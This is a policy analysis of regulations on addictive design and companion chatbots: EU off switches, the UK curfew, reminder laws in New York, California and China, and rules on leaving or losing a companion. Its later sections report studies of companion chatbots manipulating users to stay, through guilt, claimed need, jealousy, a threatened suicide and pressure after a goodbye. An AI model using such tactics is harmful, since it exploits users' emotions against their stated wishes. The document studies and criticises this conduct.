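The Commission expects the whole proposal to save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, and to cost businesses €678 million a year. These estimates also cover measures against subscription traps and misleading sales tactics, so they don't isolate the value of letting users turn off infinite scroll.

### Who has to find the switch?

Digital rights campaigners think the proposal leaves too much work to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had already called for turning off, by default, features that encourage people to spend time or money.

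The Commission considered and rejected that option, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Several members of the European Parliament want it back. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), Kathleen Van Brempt objects to "hiding an 'off' switch in the settings" of apps whose design undermines the user's choice. Her group wants addictive features to start only after the user explicitly consents.

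Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that many consumers want these features. "For adults, we want choice and transparency," she said. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation was also more favourable than EDRi, calling the proposal a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control of their time and money (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*).

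Adults could turn autoplay on or off under either default, so an appeal to choice does not settle which default is better. The default determines what happens to people who never open the settings, and the low uptake of optional deposit limits in gambling suggests that there would be many of them.

Starting with autoplay off would probably reduce viewing more, but that is an improvement only if the people who watch less are better off. Some of them, like Sunstein's Mary, would be content with whichever setting they were given. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred to opt in to such features. This figure excludes respondents who opposed any action, and people who answer consultations are seldom typical users.

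A forced choice would fit Virkkunen's argument better than the off switch does. At sign-up, the app could ask each adult whether videos should play automatically, with neither answer preselected. The prompts in the Paf trial produced many new deposit limits without a detectable effect on losses, but a gambler can set a limit too high to matter. Autoplay is either on or off, so users can't choose a restriction that has no effect. Companies could still word the question to get the answer they want, so the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces would matter here.

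Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether the proposal's general ban on manipulation might already make some features covered by Article 17 unlawful. If so, a company should not be able to defend a manipulative feature by saying that users can turn it off. The objection is sound, because users may not know they have that option.

### Britain's optional curfew

Britain plans to change the default social media settings for 16- and 17-year-olds, who are too old for its planned ban on social media accounts. The new defaults would restrict use between midnight and 6 a.m., though teenagers could switch this restriction off. They would also turn off addictive features. In the Mental Health Foundation's *Digital curfew is one step on the path to wider reform*, policy director Alexa Knight calls the change a sensible step but argues that companies should have to prove their products are safe before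 releasing them.

The British family trials offer only limited support for this curfew. Teenagers there reported falling asleep sooner, but their restriction began at 9 p.m. and their parents enforced it. A 17-year-old who can lift a midnight curfew alone is closer to the teenager with TikTok's passcode. Much would also depend on how long the curfew stays off. If it returns the next night, the teenager has to decide again each time, usually when tired. If it stays off for good, a single late-night conversation could end it permanently.

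Turning addictive features off by default may be more effective, because it doesn't rely on a teenager's self-control late at night. EU guidance on minors takes the same approach. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists streaks, read receipts, autoplay and push notifications among the features that platforms should disable by default for children. Both policies leave the content available.

### How hard can dismissal become?

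The Commission criticises TikTok's tools because users can dismiss them easily, but easy dismissal also keeps a reminder from being coercive. This raises the question of how far a regulator can go in making such tools harder to dismiss.

Maya, from the present bias example, planned to stop after 60 minutes. By her own Monday judgement, a third half hour leaves her 4 points worse off, but on Tuesday evening it feels worth 1 point, so she continues. If the app first makes her wait a minute, which she dislikes as much as losing 2 points, she stops and is 4 points better off. If a friend in trouble makes the half hour worth 30 points of enjoyment, she sits through the wait and still gains 18 points overall, whereas a limit she couldn't lift would have made her forgo 20.

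The same wait burdens people who have no problem. Omar has no present bias, and another half hour really is worth 1 point to him. He gives up because of the wait, and loses that point. If the half hour were worth 5 points, he would wait and lose 2. In general, for a user without present bias:

**loss from friction = the smaller of the value of continuing and the cost of the wait**

The wait can therefore never leave Omar more than 2 points worse off at a time, however much he values the app, while the loss from a limit that nobody can lift has no such maximum. This is a good reason to accept small frictions even for people who didn't ask for them, as long as the burden stays small for everyone. A one-minute wait might be trivial for Omar but serious for someone trying to reach a relative in an emergency, so messages and calls should be exempt.

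The same reasoning explains why TikTok's prompt had so little effect. Typing a code they already know takes users almost no effort, so the prompt stops only people who were about to stop anyway. The reasoning also shows that no single level of friction is both strong enough for the most dependent users and light enough for everyone else. If a dependent user's urge makes the next half hour feel worth 15 points, a 2-point wait won't stop her. A 16-point obstacle would, but Omar could then lose up to 16 points each time.

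A partial solution is to separate the decision to continue tonight from the decision to remove the measure for good. Continuing tonight could require a one-minute wait. Removing the measure could require one tap and take effect the next morning, much as a higher deposit limit takes effect only after a wait. Omar would remove it on his first day and never see it again, while Maya, who wants to stop on time, could keep it. Few participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment opted out of their limits permanently, although most had chosen limits that suited them.

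People who need more than a minute's wait could ask for it. An adult who requests a lock from 11 p.m. until morning, with no override, consents to a restriction that a regulator could not fairly impose on Omar. For adults who have not asked, a night-time break becomes coercive if they can't get past it, or if doing so takes the rest of the evening. The Commission has called for "effective" breaks at night without specifying whether users should be able to get past them. A break with no override may be reasonable guardianship for a 13-year-old, but TikTok's adult users would need to be able to refuse it.

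Changing the feed avoids much of this problem, because there is no warning to dismiss. With infinite scroll off, the user reaches the end of a page and taps to see more. Every post is still available, and the tap takes about a second. An adult who finds that annoying could turn infinite scroll back on, so the default would restrict almost nobody. It would also give users a natural place to stop, including those who would never have set a limit.

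## Reminder laws for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly turned to reminders for companion chatbots, which have no infinite scroll to switch off. TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely changed how long teenagers watched, but chatbot reminders are often also meant to tell users that their companion is not a person. New York, California and China all require reminders, but they differ on who sees them, when they appear and what they must contain.

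### Three laws compared

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), it covers AI systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), which gives the enacted text, requires operators to notify users when an interaction begins (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but it does not have to suggest a break.

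New York's enacted law does not require the notice to say that the companion cannot feel human emotion. Morrison Foerster reports that it does, as does Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, an interview with the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo. That wording appears in a separate bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). An operator can therefore comply with a much gentler message.

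California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires more disclosure to users the operator knows are minors. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), most users get a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. Operators must tell known minors that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours of continuing use, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must provide this reminder "by default", which suggests that someone can turn it off, but the law does not specify who.

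According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have extended the three-hourly notice to all users. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. The final law dropped both requirements, so it does not regulate the engagement features that might make reminders necessary.

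China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and aim to curb emotional dependency, according to Xinhua (2026). They cover services that simulate a person's character and sustain emotional interaction, but not customer service, work or study tools. Providers must tell all users that they are talking to AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must show a pop-up repeating that the content is AI-generated. The Measures also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

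Legal commentators disagree about which users China's two-hour reminder covers. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that it applies to users of any age. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it only for users who show signs of dependence or addiction. The broader reading seems more likely, because Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* lists the reminder among providers' general duties under the draft rules.

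China is the only one of the three to regulate how a conversation ends. Article 19 requires providers to offer convenient ways to leave, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is not human | All users, at the start and at least every three hours | Known minors, at least every three hours; others only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | All users |
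| Reminder about time or breaks | None | Known minors, at least every three hours | Every two hours of continuous use, probably for all users |
| Response to signs of dependence | None | None | Pop-up stating that the content is AI-generated |
| Rule on leaving | None | None | Service must stop promptly on request |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

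Two days of violations in New York could cost as much as the highest Chinese fine, but only the state attorney general can seek the penalty. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue. Chinese regulators can order a provider to stop offering the service, and providers must submit a safety assessment before launch. Several of the largest Chinese platforms withdrew their custom companions around the July deadline.

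Federal enforcement in the United States has been slower. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots. Just Security reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. California's operators must start filing annual reports in July 2027. These will count referrals to crisis services, not reminders, so they will not show whether anyone took a break.

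### Emotional manipulation and minors in China

Article 8 of the Chinese Measures restricts what a companion may do between reminders. Providers may not cater to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction or damage their real relationships. A companion that told a lonely user her friends had never understood her might break this rule. Providers also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, which might rule out a companion that acts hurt until the user buys it a virtual gift.

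The rule on excessive catering is harder to apply. A companion that comforts someone every evening after a bereavement might be helping them cope or making it easier to avoid their friends, and the messages could be identical in both cases. The Measures leave much of this judgement to providers. Just Security also notes that the required safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, which would show up only indirectly, for example in data on time spent using the service.

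The Measures ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Providers must identify minors and give them a special mode with time limits and periodic reminders that the companion is not real. Parents must be able to see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

These rules depend on identifying which users are minors. Just Security examined Maoxiang, a companion app from ByteDance. Under its privacy policy of 15 July, the app "may" require age verification, and switching on minor mode is left largely to users or guardians. Minors can also register with an adult's phone number or identity number, as some do to get round China's gaming limits. The ban on virtual partners applies equally to ten-year-olds and 17-year-olds, though it is easier to defend for the younger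 group.

### Newer American laws

Many American states have now passed companion laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), published in June, groups eleven of them by how often operators must remind users that they are talking to AI:

| Required interval | States |
|---|---|
| Three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
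| Three hours for adults, one hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Some of the newer laws also restrict engagement features. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that Oregon and Washington go further than California in regulating design and efforts to maximise engagement. Both laws take effect in January 2027. According to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, the state's law bars companion chatbots from using emotional appeals to make minors talk more often or for longer, and from simulating a romantic bond with them. These rules resemble China's Article 8 but protect only minors. Just Security finds no American statute comparable to China's general ban on inducing dependence in adults.

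California has since gone beyond reminders for minors. SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, limits the time minors can spend using chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version made the time limits default settings that only a parent could change. Such a default is easier to justify than a fixed limit because it leaves the final decision with parents.

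### "Not a person" and "you have been here a long time"

Reminder laws use two messages that address different problems. A notice that the companion is not human corrects a false belief, while a usage reminder helps someone who has lost track of time or is struggling to stop. New York requires only the notice, but *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the governor's announcement as reproduced by Flack Broadcasting, lists it under the heading "Interrupt extended use". California puts both messages into a single notification for minors.

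It also makes more sense to repeat a usage reminder than a notice that the companion is software. A man who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year, and knows it is software, learns nothing from being told again. A usage reminder can still give him new information, such as that it is 1 a.m. and he has been talking since ten, because he may have lost track of the time.

Soft paternalism would justify stopping the man at Mill's damaged bridge once, but not every few minutes after he has shown he knows about the damage. A repeated notice might still break the user's absorption, but any interruption could, and a message about the time would do so without commenting on the relationship.

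Combining the messages also makes them harder to evaluate. If Californian teenagers spent less time with companion chatbots after seeing both, nobody could tell which message was responsible. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning users to see the notice, the usage reminder, both or neither. They would need to measure distress and attachment as well as time spent, since a message might reduce use by making people unhappy.

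### Could the reminder do harm?

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticised mandatory "not human" reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots form strong attachments even though they already know the chatbot isn't human, whereas lawmakers assume that remembering this will make people less attached.

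Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think a reminder could strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe that, unlike a person, it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder that the companion isn't human might therefore encourage users to reveal more.

Their most serious concern is that reminders could distress users. Recent research describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which users get real comfort from a companion but are sad that it is artificial. Someone who feels that nobody else supports them may feel more alone after a reminder that their one source of support isn't human. The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect the risk to be lower when the conversation is less emotional.

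The evidence for this argument is indirect. The studies show that people can become attached to a companion they know is a chatbot. They don't show whether those people would be more attached if they didn't know, or what happens when a message interrupts a conversation. The claims about confiding and distress are predictions of how people would react to a reminder, based on findings about how they relate to chatbots. Campos-Castillo told Higley that there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from becoming attached, and called for research into the wording and timing of reminders.

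The argument also contains a tension between the claim that regular users already know the companion is software and the claim that a reminder could distress them. A reminder can cause distress only if it brings to mind something the user knows but isn't thinking about. In that case it might also make some users reconsider how much they rely on the companion, which is what lawmakers want. Both effects are plausible, and they could occur in different people or in the same person.

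There is still a good case for disclosure, because some users don't know they are talking to an AI, especially children, people with dementia and anyone who meets a chatbot on a social platform without being told. The consumer group Public Citizen describes "counterfeit people", AI systems that users may mistake for humans, as a threat to people's agency and autonomy. Someone who confides in a chatbot they believe is a human friend can't endorse the relationship on reflection until they learn the truth. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts.

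A notice at the start of a conversation, together with an honest answer whenever the user asks, would meet most of that need. The notice would reach new users before they became attached and would be less likely to interrupt a painful confession. New York also requires operators to repeat the notice *at least* every three hours, which leaves some room for tact. If the user seemed upset earlier, a company could send the notice after two and a half hours, during a conversation about films, but it could not delay the notice beyond three hours because the user was upset.

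### Session length and dependence

The laws in New York and California start their repeated reminders after three hours, on the assumption that long sessions are a warning sign. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, found stronger warning signs than long sessions. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week, and asked how strongly they agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. They classed the 74 who agreed somewhat or strongly as dependent.

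The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how closely people's answers matched their use. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two answers don't tend to rise together.

| Measure of use | Correlation with self-reported dependence | Typical answer, dependent group | Typical answer, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they use chatbots | 0.53 | Several times a day | Several times a week |
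| How their use has changed | 0.35 | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| How long a session lasts | 0.17 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough idea of its importance. By that measure, frequency accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in people's rankings on dependence, and session length for about 3 percent. Session length may still matter slightly. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.17 among 290 people would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested, but it missed the strict threshold the researchers set to avoid false positives across 80 comparisons.

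The study has larger limitations as evidence about companion laws. Participants used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only five people in the dependent group used them for companionship. Typical session length was near the bottom of the seven-point scale, so the survey provides little evidence about people who talk for three hours at a time. Participants also reported their own use, and many considered frequent use part of dependence. Some may have called themselves dependent because they used chatbots often, which would make use and dependence strongly correlated by definition.

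Many of them may not have been dependent in the sense of finding their use hard to control. The typical member of the dependent group gave the lowest possible rating to statements about difficulty controlling their use and about chatbots interfering with work, study or social life. Their comments were more often about losing skills or confidence. One programmer, for example, noticed that he wrote less code himself. Milton and colleagues conclude that the findings do not justify immediate changes to the law, but policymakers should consider frequency as well as session length.

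Reminders triggered by session length can miss short chats that add up to hours a day. Suppose Lena opens her companion 24 times a day for ten minutes, or four hours in total, often when she had meant to call a friend. Tom talks to his for three and a half hours on one Sunday a month and enjoys it. Tom would get a reminder after two hours under China's rules and after three under New York's. Lena would never get one under either if each of her chats counts as a separate interaction. California's law doesn't define how long a pause has to be to end a "continuing" interaction, so a company could restart the timer when a user stops for dinner.

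Counting how often people open the app would flag Lena, but it would also flag a blind person who uses a chatbot to describe photographs throughout the day. Flagging sharp rises in use has a similar problem, because people also use a chatbot more when they start a course or move to a country whose language they don't speak. A message such as "You have opened this app 24 times today" would at least let users decide what the number means. The company would only have to count, without judging whether anyone is dependent.

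China's requirement to detect excessive dependence is more ambitious and could lead to many mistakes. Suppose 50 of a service's 1,000 users are dependent, and its detection system flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 40 dependent users and 95 others, so about seven in ten alerts would be wrong. A false alert does little harm if the user can dismiss it, but the system would need to analyse intimate conversations to produce alerts. The alert that China requires also suits the problem poorly, because it tells users that the content is AI-generated when they may be struggling to stop using the service.

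Milton and colleagues found that people who called themselves dependent said a chatbot's validation or support of their thoughts and feelings somewhat increased their use, while for the others it made little difference. None of the other 14 design features they asked about clearly separated the two groups. This result gives some support to another part of the Chinese rules, Article 8's concern with excessive catering, although people who rely on a chatbot may simply notice its support more.

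### Reminders that companies chose

OpenAI began to suggest breaks during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, three months before New York's law took effect. A company can adjust such a message more easily than a legislature can, for example by delaying it during a crisis, showing it sooner to people who ask for it, or dropping wording that users find hurtful. But the company earns more, directly or indirectly, when people keep using the product, so it has less reason to choose the version that most reduces use.

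Companies could measure the effect of the reminder by withholding it from a random share of users and comparing the two groups' use and wellbeing a month later. Counting how many people stop after a reminder is not enough, because some would have stopped anyway and others may return ten minutes later. Results from other products suggest the effect will be small. A pop-up on a gambling site, for example, ended only about 1 percent of long sessions. TikTok's figures on its own prompt became public through a lawsuit, so regulators who want such evidence should probably require companies to publish it.

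### What the user can refuse

Legislatures, not users, choose these reminders, but the reminders are not ordinarily coercive because users can dismiss them and carry on. For someone with no other company, a repeated "not human" notice could be a psychological burden, and in New York no user can decline it in advance. An adult who has read the notice and finds it painful should be able to turn off the repeats, perhaps with a check every few months. Usage reminders should have the same option, so that people who find them useful can keep them.

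The purpose of the reminders is mostly clear to users. China's alerts, which respond to signs of dependence, are less clear unless the provider explains what triggered them. For example, a user who sees a pop-up after mentioning a divorce might reasonably wonder who is reading the conversation.

Reminders differ in how well they serve goals that users endorse. An initial notice that the chatbot is software is easy to justify, because nearly everyone would want to know this about a supposed friend. A usage reminder helps people who had meant to stop earlier, and others can dismiss it with a tap. Repeated notices that the chatbot is software are harder to justify, because they may most affect people who already know this and would rather not dwell on it.

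Article 8 restricts the company, but it can also affect users who want what it forbids. An adult may prefer a companion that flatters him and may not regret the friendships he has let lapse. The ban on manipulation is easier to defend than the ban on catering to users, since few people would want a product to talk them into harmful decisions. A rule that let adults choose a more affectionate companion but barred it from using guilt or threats would respect both preferences.

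China's exit rule needs the least justification because it applies only after the user has decided to leave. The provider must then act on that decision at once. The rule doesn't restrict users who want to keep talking. A chatbot that answers "goodbye" with another question works against the user's stated choice, even if the question sounds friendly.

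## Leaving a companion chatbot, and losing one

A user can lose control over a relationship with a companion chatbot if the chatbot presses them to stay when they want to leave, or if the company removes it against their wishes. Rules against manipulative design address the pressure to stay, but they don't protect users from suddenly losing a companion. A company may even remove companions to comply with a safety rule.

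### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, and its reply is the company's last chance to keep them there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three collections of chatbot conversations for about 60 farewell phrases. The phrases appeared in 12 to 23 percent of conversations but in more than 50 percent of very long ones, so the most absorbed users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

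The researchers then audited six companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers next sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were manipulative.

The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai, an average of 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced none, so the average across all six apps was 31 percent.

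These figures come from short, simulated chats with new companions, so they may not match what long-term users see. They also depend on a judgement about which replies are manipulative. The most common type of reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon, but a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without trying to manipulate anyone. The audit also does not show that the companies designed these replies, since they could result from a model's training or from a character description that another user wrote.

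### How long people stay

To test whether the replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send it a goodbye. The companion answered with a randomly assigned reply, and participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a slightly cooler neutral one, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

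| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
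| Suggestion that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", added about 80 seconds. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the multiple is so high mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. Lena, the invented user who opens her companion 24 times a day, would spend an extra 33 minutes a day if she said goodbye each time and the effect never weakened. The experiment can't show whether it would weaken.

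Curiosity partly explained why the hint kept people talking, while the other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they wanted to leave in 75 percent of them, and answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings, in 43 percent.

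The experiment has two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have minded staying. The neutral reply closed the conversation, whereas almost any question invites an answer, so a friendly "Are you doing anything nice tonight?" might also have kept people for a minute. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from manipulation.

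A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation. It does not seem to require an established attachment, so a rule protecting only long-term users would miss many of the people the hint affects.

The ratings suggest that competition between companies won't solve the problem. Claims of need and physical restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit, but the hint did not, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that listened to its customers might therefore drop the first two tactics but keep the hint, which works best.

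### Companions that express need

Companion chatbots can pressure users to stay throughout the relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it and would not accept her answer. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion reacted so jealously to a woman's real boyfriend that she started calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend".

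In the most serious case, a companion chatbot threatened to kill itself when its user wanted to break up. Another user's companion would quarrel with and block her. Winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

A sample of 16 people can't show how common this is, especially since the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships. Six of the 16 had ended the relationship, so the pressure did not stop everyone from leaving. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, modelling it on a character in a book. The provider could still have prevented any character from making that threat to someone trying to leave.

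People can feel guilty towards a companion chatbot even when they know it is software. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real. The cause of the guilt would have been removed if the chatbot had not acted hurt, whereas a "not human" reminder would have told this user nothing new.

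### Writing and testing a rule

China's Measures already require a companion service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. To enforce such a duty, a regulator has to define which replies break it. A rule could require that when a user signals that they want to end a conversation, cancel a subscription or delete a companion, the next reply accepts that decision. "Sleep well, I enjoyed talking to you" would comply. A reply would break the rule if it asked the user to stay, asked a new question, claimed that leaving hurts the companion, or hinted at something the user would learn only by staying.

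The rule would need a few exceptions. A chatbot should still offer help if a goodbye suggests that the user may harm themselves, and it should be able to warn them about unsaved work. In fiction, the rule should apply when the user leaves the conversation, not when their character leaves a scene, because a character in a thriller may grab another by the arm to stop them leaving. An exit button outside the story would settle unclear cases.

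The rule should also cover notifications for some hours after a goodbye, since companies could otherwise move the plea there. While visiting her boyfriend, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants got messages asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

Regulators could test compliance by repeating the audit with many more goodbyes, using both new accounts and old ones, and judges who don't know which app they are rating. The number of tests matters. If an app produces no manipulative replies in 200 tests, as Flourish did, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. The usual approximation, at 95 percent confidence, is:

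**highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of tests without a violation**

Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would therefore take 3,000 replies with no instances. That is practical if software can send the messages, as it could for Chai and Flourish. A regulator could require other companies to allow this too.

Companies could also report how many users are still chatting five minutes after saying goodbye. This figure would be ambiguous on its own, because people change their minds, but a large rise after a model update would be a good reason to look at how the chatbot replies to goodbyes.

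Chen and Hiniker's participants also described companions ending every message with a question, which a rule about goodbyes would not prevent. These questions prolong a chat much as autoplay prolongs viewing, but many people like a companion that seems interested in them. A setting to turn the questions off would suit these users better than a ban on the questions.

Like China's exit rule, this rule restricts the provider and leaves the user free to keep talking, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which users are dependent. Some adults enjoy a chatbot that is reluctant to say goodbye. They would lose that by default, but they could ask for it. A plea to stay doesn't work against users' wishes in the same way if they requested it, provided the request was explicit and not just a clause in the terms of service.

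### When the provider ends it

The best-documented loss of a companion feature happened at Replika. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed sexual roleplay without warning for everyone, including adults in other countries who had paid for it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". In March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

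In late 2025, Character.AI first limited the time under-18s could spend in open-ended chat, then ended such chat for that age group. Around July 2026, as China's Measures took effect, the operators of the chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended customised companions. The Measures ban virtual partners only for minors, but the suspensions also took the feature away from adults.

A company does not usually coerce its customers by closing a product. On Wertheimer's account, coercion depends largely on whether people end up worse off than they ought to be, and nobody has a right to make a company run a chatbot forever. But Replika sold a lifetime subscription for $299.99 and let subscribers choose "spouse" as their companion's role. A company that sells a lasting relationship owes it to its customers to at least warn them and explain why before ending it. When a government requires the removal,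 it must also justify overriding adults who accept the risk.

### Distress after a loss

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the change, posts that software classed as negative rose from an average of 23 a day to 141. Much of this increase came from busier forums, as total daily posts roughly quadrupled. But the share of posts classed as negative also rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it barely changed over the same weeks of 2022. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

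The change almost certainly caused real distress, but the posts can't show how many users felt it. People who didn't mind had little reason to post, and those who were most upset may have posted many times.

Grief over a companion is different from dependence. In a survey of 120 people from Replika's official online communities, participants expected to mourn their companion more than a car or a favourite app, but less than a pet (64 points out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet). People can grieve for a pet without having struggled to control the time they spent with it. Distress after losing a companion shows that it mattered, which is a reason to end it carefully, but doesn't show whether the relationship was harmful or good.

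Some of the teenagers' accounts come closer to dependence. One user had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. Another couldn't bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement with an AI coding tool. An outage takes the companion away without changing its personality, so the reaction is to the loss of access alone. However, these are individual accounts, and Namvarpour and colleagues inferred the writers' ages from their posts.

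The same collection includes reactions to age restrictions. One user said that an app had helped them manage their mental health and that they had lost access because they were a minor. Others supported sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, but objected to losing the comfort and creative writing, and wanted time to adjust.

The way a relationship with a companion chatbot ends may affect how people cope. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is a close reading of about 800 Reddit posts about the end or disruption of such relationships. Users expressed more closure when they had chosen to leave than when the company had changed or removed their companion. This may be partly because people who choose to leave are more ready for the relationship to end.

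The researchers also found that users who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One user repeatedly loaded saved conversations into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction.

### Sudden removal or a gradual ending

The case for sudden removal is strongest when a product endangers people. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after a 14-year-old who had used one of its chatbots intensively for months died by suicide. A lawsuit alleges that the company's design encouraged emotional dependency without adequate safeguards. In one account that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, a chatbot continued a sexual scene after the user said they were underage. If a company can't prevent such replies, delaying removal to give users notice exposes more children to them.

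Continued use may also carry less visible risks. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Reddit users who started using Replika with similar users who did not. The Replika users went on to use more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. This does not show that stopping would reverse the change, but some people could still be better off after an ending that hurts at first.

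Whether to allow a few more weeks depends on the rate of severe distress that a gradual withdrawal would prevent and the rate at which the chatbot seriously harms users in the meantime. Suppose sudden removal would severely distress 20 of every 1,000 users, and a four-week taper would halve this to 10. If the chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000 each week, the taper spares ten people severe distress but allows four serious harms. If it harms five in 1,000 each week, the taper allows 20 serious harms and sudden removal is better. Where the harm could be a death, the company should remove the chatbot at once even if the weekly risk is far lower. None of the studies described here measures either rate.

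A company can explain even a sudden removal. Many Replika users reportedly did not know why their companion had changed or how long the change would last. The company could have sent them a message that day explaining what it had removed, why, and whether it would return. This would have taken little effort and would not have delayed the removal. For teenagers who have relied on a companion in a crisis, the message should also include where they can reach a person.

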